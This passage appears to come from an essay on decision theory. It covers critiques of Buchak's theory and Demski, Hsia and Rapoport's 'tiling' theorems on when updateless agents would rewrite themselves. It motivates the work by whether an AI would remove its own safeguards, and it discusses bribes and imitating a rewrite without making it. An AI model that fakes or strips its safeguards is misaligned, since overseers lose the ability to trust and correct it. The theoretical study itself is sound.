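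Defenders of Buchak's theory could reply that it was never meant for choices between theories. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as universal, and that instructing a broker is formally the same as an ordinary choice between lotteries. A defender could also give up the standard way of updating probabilities, and let the investor's probability that the company will go bust change when she learns that the choice is on offer. That would remove the conflict, but it is a lot to give up. The most promising reply may be that the 11% chance and the consolation prize of £1 million were chosen to cause trouble, and that few people will be in that position. Pettigrew and colleagues admit that their wider calculations only partly meet this objection.

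None of this settles whether CDT or EDT is self-recommending. Pettigrew's proof assumes that the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice, and he left both theories for future work. It was already clear that a CDT agent would take a pill to become a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor examined it. Pettigrew and colleagues don't hold this against CDT, because the pill causes the agent to face a better problem later. They suggest that a theory should have to recommend itself only when the choice of strategy neither affects nor gives evidence about which problems arise. In his lecture, though, Pettigrew wonders whether every theory undermines itself when choices and states are connected.

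### A rewrite and its imitation

*Understanding Trust* (2025) studies agents in those situations. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport ask when a property of an agent "tiles", meaning that the agent has no motive to remove the property from its later selves. Their interest comes from AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system would prefer to remove it, but the theorems are about abstract agents.

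Research on tiling began in 2013 with agents that act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem soon became an obstacle. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. To rely on its successor's proofs, an agent needs to believe that any P its successor proves is true. If both use the same system and the agent can prove that general claim, it can prove anything, including falsehoods. Stuart Armstrong pointed out the same year that this obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he had no positive result. Demski and colleagues set out to supply one for updateless decision theory.

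In their model, the agent's memories count as part of what it observes. Some of the responses in its policy are rewrites, which force it to respond in particular ways to other observations. Every rewrite has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot could solder a new connection into its own circuits, or it could pretend to solder one and leave the circuits as they were.

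This lets them define the *effective policy*, which describes how the agent behaves once the effects of all its rewrites are included. They replace each rewrite with its imitation, add to the policy the responses that the rewrite would have forced, and repeat until no rewrites are left. Suppose a robot's policy is to solder itself on Monday so that it turns left on Tuesday instead of right. Its effective policy is to wave the soldering iron on Monday and turn left on Tuesday.

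The main assumption, called Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility for the agent. It is a version of the familiar idea of a fair problem. Demski and colleagues say that any tiling theorem needs some such assumption, because the environment could otherwise punish agents that tile.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The theorems cover two versions of UDT, both due to Dai. In both, the agent evaluates its options using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. In UDT 1.0, it considers one observation at a time and picks the response with the highest expected utility under those beliefs. In UDT 1.1, it picks the whole policy at once.

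UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can act differently when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and picks green twice. An agent using UDT 1.0 has to guess what it will do in the other round. If it gives green a probability of g there, pressing green is worth $10 × g and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below 1/3. It can therefore press red in both rounds and get only $5.

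The theorem for UDT 1.1 says that, given Policy Fairness, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself. The proof runs as follows. Take any policy π that includes a rewrite, and let eff(π) be its effective policy. By construction, eff(π) contains no rewrites, so its own effective policy is just itself:

eff(eff(π)) = eff(π)

The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility:

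EU(π) = EU(eff(π))

So for every policy with a rewrite, there is an equally good policy without one. This proves that no policy with a rewrite can be better than every policy without one.

The theorem covers Newcomb's problem, which modification independence had excluded from Everitt and colleagues' result. A predictor who fills the box for any agent that would take one box treats π and eff(π) alike. A UDT 1.1 agent can get the box filled just by having one-boxing in its policy, so it gains nothing from a rewrite that would force it to one-box. But the agent may still be indifferent to rewriting itself, and the proof doesn't rule out that it will do so for no gain.

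### Where a payment enters

Rewarding behaviour doesn't break Policy Fairness. If someone pays the robot to turn left on Tuesday, it can solder itself so that it turns left or just turn left, and it gets the money either way. To give the agent a reason to rewrite itself, the outsider has to pay for the rewrite, not for anything the agent could do without it.

Suppose the outsider offers the agent 40 for a rewrite that forces behaviour costing the agent 30, and pays only if the agent then behaves as the rewrite requires. The value of each policy depends on whether he can tell an agent that has rewritten itself from one that only behaves as if it had.

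| Policy | He can't tell | He can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 10 | 10 |
| Imitate the rewrite, then behave as it would have required | 10 | −30 |
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0 |

If he can't tell, the agent can earn the money without rewriting itself, as the theorem requires. If he can, two policies with the same effective policy differ by 40, so Policy Fairness fails and a UDT 1.1 agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A threat to punish agents for keeping their theory works the same way. Policy Fairness is an assumption about what the agent expects, so the agent must also believe the offer for it to break the assumption.

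### Trusting choices that the agent can't foresee

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with their first theorem, because an agent using UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one huge calculation and never has to trust a later self to work anything out. Real agents decide many things only when they come up. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had argued in 2013 that a useful result must allow for this, and that an agent should be able to trust its successor because of how the successor reasons, without knowing in advance what it will do.

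UDT 1.0 fits that description better, but it needs another assumption. In the button game, an agent that was sure it would press red in the other round would pay up to $5 for a rewrite that made it press green in both. The second theorem therefore assumes what Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good on its own. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green can look worse in each round.

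Given Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a rewrite. Suppose it did after some observation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, that version's response to the observation would then be at least as good as the rewrite. That response isn't a rewrite, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

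Their third theorem gets closer to what they want. Here a rewrite may force only one response, which can't be a further rewrite. For convenience, say that the agent chooses today and that the rewrite would force its response tomorrow. The agent knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0 tomorrow, but it need not know what it will choose. The proof compares the rewrite with ordinary actions in six steps:

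1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as its imitation would be if the agent were going to give the forced response tomorrow anyway. This is a narrower fairness assumption.
2. That is at most the value of today's best ordinary action, given the same response tomorrow.
3. That in turn is at most the value of the best combination of an ordinary action today and a response tomorrow.
4. The agent expects at least as much from today's best action if it is told only that tomorrow's response will be the one from the best combination, and not which response that is.
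5. The agent is certain that this response is also the one UDT 1.0 would pick tomorrow on its own merits.
6. The agent already knows that it will use UDT 1.0 tomorrow, so being told this adds nothing. What remains is the value of today's best ordinary action.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. A payment of R for the rewrite would change only the equality in step 1. The rest of the argument would still hold, so the rewrite would be worth at most R more than the best ordinary action. The theorem therefore implies that the agent would never rewrite itself at a loss, but it doesn't rule out a successful bribe.

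### The limits that Demski and colleagues report

The restriction to a single response matters a lot here because replacing a decision theory means changing many responses. The first two theorems allow a rewrite to change many at once, but a rewrite in this model is still a fixed list of new responses that always takes effect. Those responses can't depend on the current policy.

Every policy must also have exactly one effective policy, which rules out some chains of rewrites. Suppose one rewrite makes the robot turn left at a junction and another makes it turn right there. The result depends on which rewrite takes effect last, so there is no single effective policy. Or suppose a rewrite triggered by a red light installs a rewrite triggered by a green light, which installs the first one again. Replacing these rewrites with imitations would never end. Demski and colleagues exclude both kinds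 of chain by assumption, and they aren't convinced that this is the best way to handle them.

Step 4 of the third proof requires a lot of self-knowledge. The agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, though it doesn't have to know what that choice is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also have probabilities about its own probabilities, which can lead to contradictions unless the theory that governs them is built carefully.

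They expect to be able to relax the limit on rewrites, though not to remove it for agents that learn. An agent can try a temporary change and learn from the results whether it was a good idea. A permanent change affects infinitely many later responses, so the agent never sees all the consequences and can't fully evaluate the change by experience. An outsider who wants the new theory to last forever is asking for a change of this kind.

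The hardest problem is that real agents don't know all the consequences of what they believe. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. The earliest probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent has done little computation. An agent following UDT acts on its earliest beliefs. If those beliefs are used to calculate how large a reward or penalty would make the agent switch theories, the result could be almost anything too.

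Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it works out later whenever doing so is to its advantage. For example, in a variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased by an unknown amount, and the agent sees some trial tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay the $10 if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. So an agent should update on a piece of information when the predictor does. They conjecture that a realistic version of UDT 1.0 could reason this way and still tile, but they have no proof.

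Demski has since put less effort into perfecting decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile on the site of the research training programme MATS, he now studies trust between agents that do update on what they learn. In his model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other.
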